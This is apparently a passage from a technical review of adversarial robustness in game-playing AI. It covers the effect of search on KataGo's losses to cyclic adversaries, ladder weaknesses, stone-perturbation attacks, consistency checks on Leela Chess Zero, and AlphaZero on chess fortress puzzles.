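To check whether the adversaries needed to search more than their victims, Tseng and colleagues kept the victims at 512 visits and reduced the adversaries' search. With 64 visits, an eighth of what the victims used, the three adversaries still won between 55% and 91% of their games, and the stall adversary did as well as it had with 600. With no search at all, they won between 13% and 29%. Some search therefore helps these adversaries carry out their attacks, but they don't need more than their victims use.

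### Inference-compute robustness

Inference compute is the computation a program uses while playing rather than during training. Tseng and colleagues define a program's inference-compute robustness against an adversary as how quickly the program's win rate rises with this computation. They reason that a robust system should be able to correct its own mistakes if it gets more time to check its work.

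In simplified notation, let $w_n(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{adv}})$ be the win rate of program $\pi$ against the adversary $\pi_{\mathrm{adv}}$ when $\pi$ uses $n$ visits per move. Measured per doubling of search, the robustness is

$$I(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{adv}}) = w_{2n}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{adv}}) - w_n(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{adv}})$$

To get a single figure for the program, Tseng and colleagues take the slowest improvement against any adversary under consideration.

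Tseng and colleagues compare how much a program improves against an adversary as its search increases with how much it improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the program gains much less against the adversary, search is failing to correct the errors that the adversary exploits. All the defended victims fail this test against their strongest adversaries, because they need more search to beat those adversaries than to beat the copies of themselves. They do fairly well against the gift and atari adversaries.

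The published win rates allow a rough version of this comparison. A win rate $p$ corresponds to a rating difference of

$$d = 400 \log_{10} \frac{p}{1-p}$$

so an adversary that wins 75% of its games is 191 points ahead of its victim, and one that wins 56% is 42 points ahead. The May 2024 network therefore gained 149 points on the big adversary between 4,096 and 65,536 visits, which is four doublings, or about 37 points per doubling.

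| Victim | Adversary | Range of visits | Victim's gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final iterated | ninth round | 4,096 to 65,536 | 30 points |
| May 2024 | big | 4,096 to 65,536 | 37 |
| 2022 | original cyclic | 4,096 to 10 million | 41 |
| May 2023 | fine-tuned original | 4,096 to 100,000 | 54 |
| December 2023 | continuous | 4,096 to 65,536 | 70 |
| Final iterated | atari | 512 to 4,096 | 268 |
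| Final iterated | stall | 512 to 4,096 | 304 |
| 2022 | passing, with recursive search | 8 to 16 | 767 |

In ordinary play, the 2022 network gains about 210 points per doubling between 512 and 4,096 visits. The gain may be smaller at higher visit counts. Wang and colleagues' estimate for an older network works out at 148 points per doubling between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, and the transformer's estimated rating rises by 111 points between 32,768 and 65,536 visits. All of these figures are well above the 30 to 70 points per doubling that KataGo gains against the best cyclic adversaries.

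Increasing the May 2024 network's search to 65,536 visits reduced the big adversary's win rate from 75% to 56%. If the network had gained 148 Elo points per doubling of visits, that win rate would have dropped to about 9%. The ninth-round adversary's win rate dropped from 59% to 42%, but the same gain per doubling would have reduced it to about 5%.

KataGo gains more from search against the atari, stall and passing adversaries than in ordinary play. Search corrects some of the network's errors very efficiently, so the small gains against the other adversaries do not reflect a general failure of search in strange positions. The difference probably depends on how many moves pass before the harm appears and on how badly the network misjudges the positions in between.

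These rates are approximate. Some come from 50 games or fewer, and the adversaries didn't train against the highest search settings or predict the victims' searches accurately. Both weaknesses in the adversaries make search look more protective than it is, so it would probably help less against an adversary suited to each setting.

A program that already beats an adversary without search can't improve its win rate by searching, so under this definition it would score zero, the same as a program that always loses. The measure is therefore useful only for adversaries that win a fair share of their games when the program searches little.

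At 37 points per doubling, the May 2024 network would need about 15 doublings beyond 65,536 visits, or about two billion visits per move, to cut the big adversary's win rate to 5%. This extrapolation is very rough, and it assumes that the adversary stays the same while KataGo's search grows by a factor of 30,000.

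## Tests on other unfamiliar positions in Go and chess

Before 2022, Go players knew of several weaknesses in strong programs besides misjudging cyclic groups, and KataGo's developers had patched some of them. Researchers have also constructed Go and chess positions whose right answer a person can check. Strong programs sometimes get these badly wrong, even with a lot of search.

Wang and colleagues list the known weaknesses of Go programs, drawing largely on conversations with David Wu. They think the cyclic weakness stands out because it persists even when the program searches a great deal, regularly decides the game, and doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. The other weaknesses have only some of these features.

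### Ladders and other patched weaknesses

A ladder is often the first tactic that a beginner learns. Suppose Black has just threatened a white stone, which has one liberty left:

1. White extends onto that liberty. The group now has two liberties.
2. Black fills one of them, so the group is down to one again.
3. White extends once more, at a right angle to the last extension, and has two liberties.
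4. Black fills one, and the same shape now stands one point further along the diagonal.

At each turn, White has only one way to keep running and Black has only one way to keep threatening capture. If the staircase runs into the edge of the board or a black stone, White has no room left and Black captures the whole group. If it runs into a white stone, White escapes, and Black's stones are usually spread too thinly to defend. A single stone on the far side of the board can therefore decide the outcome dozens of moves before the staircase reaches it.

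A ladder that runs for 12 diagonal steps takes about 48 moves. A person can trace its path with a finger, but a tree search has to follow it move by move. Suppose, for illustration, that the policy head gives each correct move a prior of 0.9 and the value head rates all continuations equally. Then $0.9^{48}$ of the visits, or about one in 157, follow the ladder to its end. With priors of 0.8, about one in 45,000 do. Ladder moves are far more obvious than the quiet moves of a cyclic attack, but a ladder takes many more moves.

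Many Go programs have misjudged ladders, especially early in training or with little search, and some misjudged them even with thousands of visits per move. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) tested how well the activations of two Go networks could predict keywords from human commentary. Of the four patterns tested, ladders were by far the hardest to predict. One of the networks, trained by imitation, often played ladders incorrectly.

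KataGo avoids the problem by using conventional code to read ladders. Because a ladder hardly branches, a short routine can play it out to the end and give the network the result as an input. Wu included inputs for the stones that a ladder can capture now, those it could have captured one and two turns earlier, and the moves that would catch the opponent's stones in a ladder.

Go programs also sometimes missed captures of very large groups that were only a move or two away, in positions that an intermediate human would judge correctly. KataGo's liberty inputs reduce these mistakes, and its added training positions help in openings such as the Flying Dagger, where missing one unusual move leads to a disadvantage.

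Another old trick is mirror Go, in which a player copies the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. Programs usually have no special defence against it, but over a long game they tend to play a good move that happens to break the symmetry, so the trick wins only occasionally.

Hard-coding the right answer works when someone already knows about the weakness and can write a routine for it. Wang and colleagues learned about the cyclic weakness only after their adversary found it.

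### Go positions with a provable answer

Wang and colleagues also hand-built a position that Black can win by following a simple rule. Black has several separate columns of stones, with two empty points between each column and the next. If White plays between two columns, Black immediately connects them. Otherwise, Black connects any two columns that are still separate. Black eventually connects all the columns, surrounding a large white group, and captures it.

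When KataGo played both sides from this position, it lost 40% of the games as Black. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because Black has to follow the rule without a mistake over a long stretch of play. As a hypothetical example, if White challenged ten gaps and Black answered each correctly 95% of the time, Black would get through all ten in only about 60% of games.

Black always wins this position with perfect play, but a value head that gave Black a 60% chance would still be accurate for KataGo's own play. The test therefore mainly shows KataGo failing to carry out a plan. KataGo also plays the attacker in this test, and an opponent that deliberately tested every gap might win more often.

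A constructed position can prove that a program makes an error without proving that an opponent could reach that position in a game. KataGo might never let a real game reach this board. Wang and colleagues therefore say that finding such a board is in many ways a simpler problem than training an opponent.

Computers can also prove the answers to some realistic Go problems. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined solutions to problems in which a player has to save a group. Their program searches until it has proved that the group can live however the opponent plays, and it ignores moves too far away to matter. It solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known book within five minutes each.

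In one of seven problems studied closely, the program's network gave inaccurate values for the first two moves of two winning lines. Its estimates matched the proven result only after the third move. The book listed only one of those lines as correct, so even an expert's answer key can be incomplete. The network was small and specialised, with five blocks of layers, so its errors are weak evidence about KataGo's. But the same proofs could be used to test KataGo without relying on the judgement of a person or another program.

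### Adding stones that should make no difference

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, searched automatically for positions that Go programs misjudge. They added one or two stones to positions from 99 games by professionals and strong programs. The stones had to lie inside one player's territory, where an extra stone usually changes nothing.

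KataGo with 800 visits served as an examiner. A stone counted as meaningless if adding it changed the examiner's estimated winning chance by at most 10 percentage points. The program under test also had to judge the original position correctly.

The researchers then looked for added stones that made the tested program's estimated winning chance wrong by at least 50 percentage points, or made it choose a move that lowered its winning chance by at least that much. They counted an attack on a game as successful if they found one such position in it. The table shows their results for KataGo on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, had played against itself.

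| KataGo's visits | Games with a badly wrong evaluation | Games with a badly wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

These figures allow up to two added stones. With only one added stone, the attack still caused a badly wrong move in 21% of games at 50 visits. The 68% figure comes from 13 of only 19 games, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 43% to 87%.

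The success rates also make these errors look more common than they are, because an attack needs only one altered position that causes a bad move. Each of the 99 games offered about 600,000 altered positions on average. When KataGo used no search, the attack had it evaluate about 128,000 positions per game. Nearly all altered positions must have been harmless.

In one example, Black could capture a group of white stones and gain a large area. After Lan and colleagues added two pointless stones, KataGo with 50 visits saved four of its own stones instead. The policy head gave the winning move such a low prior that the search didn't find that it was good.

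Lan and colleagues showed 100 of their examples to three amateur players. The amateurs quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 cases, and accepted the other ten after more thought. They could tell that the program's resulting move was a mistake in every case where it had played without search, but in only 70% of the cases where it had searched. Search therefore made the remaining mistakes harder to spot, as well as rarer.

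The cyclic attack was tested on KataGo at clearly superhuman settings, but these tests used only weaker ones. Wang and colleagues' estimated ratings would make the 2022 network at 50 visits slightly weaker than the best human player.

Lan and colleagues found that the networks relied too heavily on the most recent move, which partly supports the objection that the added stones imply an unrealistic move history. When the researchers averaged KataGo's policy over two histories with the same stones played in different orders, the success rate of one-stone attacks on its moves fell from 84% to 58%, and that of two-stone attacks fell from 100% to 89%. The false history therefore explains some of the errors, but probably not all of them.

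The attack worked less well when one player was far stronger than the other. In 20 games between a strong KataGo network and a much weaker one using five visits, adding a single stone never produced a bad enough move. Lan and colleagues suggest that the winner in such games is too obvious for the program to get wrong. But in the cyclic attack, KataGo makes its decisive mistake when it is far ahead, so the two methods probably expose different weaknesses.

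Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't steer a program into the positions they found, whereas the cyclic adversary steers its opponent into the positions it exploits, using only legal moves from an empty board.

### Equivalent positions in chess

In chess, too, it is often impossible for a person to say whether a superhuman program has evaluated a position correctly. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, got around this by comparing positions that must have the same value. If a program $f$ evaluates positions $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ that are related in a way $P$, and this relation guarantees a relation $Q$ between their true values, then the program should satisfy

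$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \Rightarrow Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots)$$

If it doesn't, at least one of its evaluations is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

They tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman open-source chess program that combines a neural network with tree search, at 400 visits. It evaluates positions on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. They used four checks:

- Rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the value if there are no pawns and neither player can castle.
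- Exchanging the two players' positions, including whose turn it is, shouldn't change the value for the player to move.
- If a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the value.
- Playing the program's own recommended move shouldn't change the value much.

| Check | Positions | Evaluations differ by over 0.05 | By over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
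| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging the players | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large errors were rare, but some were severe. Rotating or mirroring one board changed the estimated winning chance by 69 percentage points. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that let White force checkmate. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to zero.

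The tests with rotations and reflections found the most large errors. They also used the least familiar positions, because Fluri and colleagues generated those at random and took the positions for the other tests from a database of games. But they compared seven transformed versions of each board and recorded the largest difference, which made large errors more likely to be found. The table therefore doesn't show how much the unfamiliarity contributed to the errors.

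Eight times as many visits reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the check and the size of the error. The decline was nearly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. If that trend continued, reducing failures a hundredfold would take 160 to 6,100 times as much search.

Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the most promising positions, to look for inconsistencies under rotation and reflection. At 1,600 visits, it found differences above 0.75 up to about 20 times as often as random sampling, though these remained rare. Small differences were less common than in the random sample. Random testing would therefore overstate the program's reliability against someone searching for its worst errors.

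The checks can't find an error that a program makes consistently. KataGo probably overrates a dead loop whichever way the board is turned, so rotating the board wouldn't reveal the mistake, though following its recommended moves until its estimate collapsed would. The pairs of Go positions with a closed and a broken loop work on the same principle, but someone has to know which feature to change.

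More recent studies have applied such tests to language models that play or evaluate chess, and show how hard it is to build a fair comparison. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared positions with their left–right mirror images. Mirroring moves the kings to files from which they can't castle. In 349 of the study's 500 pairs, castling was possible in the original but not in the mirror image, so the two positions were only approximately equivalent.

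*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that language models made more illegal moves when pieces stood on random squares. But the player to move was in check in 54% of those positions, compared with 0.4% of familiar ones, and a check leaves few legal moves. Among positions without a check, the rate of illegal moves still rose, but by less, so much of the apparent effect of unfamiliarity came from the checks. GPT-4o's rate without a check, for example, rose from 32.7% in fairly familiar positions to 51.7% in random ones.

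### Fortresses and other chess puzzles

Some chess positions are easy for people but hard for programs. In a fortress, the weaker side arranges its pieces so that the stronger side can't break through, and the game is a draw despite a large difference in material. A person can see that nothing will change, but a program may have to search ahead until the game is drawn by rule, after 50 moves by each player without a capture or pawn move.

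In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaZero on puzzles of this kind. Their Penrose set contains 53 fortresses and related positions, including variants of a puzzle by the physicist Roger Penrose. In that puzzle, White draws by moving the king to a neighbouring white square, and every other move loses. A quickly trained version of AlphaZero predicted a win for White before searching and a loss afterwards, both of which were wrong. In a similar position, search corrected the estimate from a win to a draw.

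They also trained a team of ten players that share one network but play in different styles. Nine received a reward for winning and another for placing their pieces differently from the others. The tenth, the main player, received only the reward for winning. On each puzzle, every player searched separately, and then a fixed rule that did not use the solution selected one player's answer.

The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. Apart from the first column of figures, all results are for 100 million visits.

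| Puzzle set | AlphaZero, 1 million visits | AlphaZero, 100 million | Team's main player | Team's selected answer | At least one player right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge (multi-step puzzles) | 29 | 30 | 42 | 42 | 53 |
| Penrose | 41 | 45 | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| Hard Talkchess | 32 | 66 | 68 | 78 | 84 |
| Lichess | 86 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 99 |

Giving AlphaZero a hundred times as much search doubled its success on the Hard Talkchess puzzles, which chess enthusiasts had collected because they were difficult for programs. The extra search barely helped on the Challenge and Penrose sets. Similarly, adding search quickly enabled KataGo to defeat some adversaries but hardly helped it against others.

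The team did better on every set, but differences between its players didn't always explain the gain. Selecting from all ten answers was no better than using the main player's on the Challenge and Penrose sets, but it added nearly ten percentage points on Hard Talkchess. The team also used about ten times as much search as a single player. In a separate test on the Lichess puzzles, however, a diverse team solved more puzzles than the main player did with the same number of attempts, which suggests that the extra search wasn't the only reason for the gain.

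Zahavy and colleagues fully trained only one AlphaZero and one team, so chance could explain some of the main player's advantage. They also tried six ways of choosing training opponents, including methods designed for games with rock-paper-scissors cycles, and none was clearly better on the puzzles.

Conventional chess programs had trouble with these positions too. With 20 minutes per move, Stockfish 15 solved 51% of the Challenge set and 57% of the Penrose set. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses, did only slightly better. People had chosen many of these puzzles to trick programs, so the low scores don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary games.

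Training on the puzzles helped much more than search. Zahavy and colleagues had the quickly trained AlphaZero start half its self-play games from puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. Its success rate rose from 4% to 96% on the Penrose set and from 12% to 76% on the Challenge set. It reached 100% on the Penrose set after further changes, including starting some games closer to the 50-move limit, which made the draw easier to reach.

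They then tested whether this training carried over to positions it hadn't included. When they divided the Penrose set at random, AlphaZero trained on 36 positions and solved 15 of the other 17. Most of those 17 had close variants among the training positions. When they held out the original Penrose puzzle and all its variants, AlphaZero solved only 2 of 17. Similarly, retraining KataGo stopped the cyclic attacks it had trained on, but new versions of the attack still worked.
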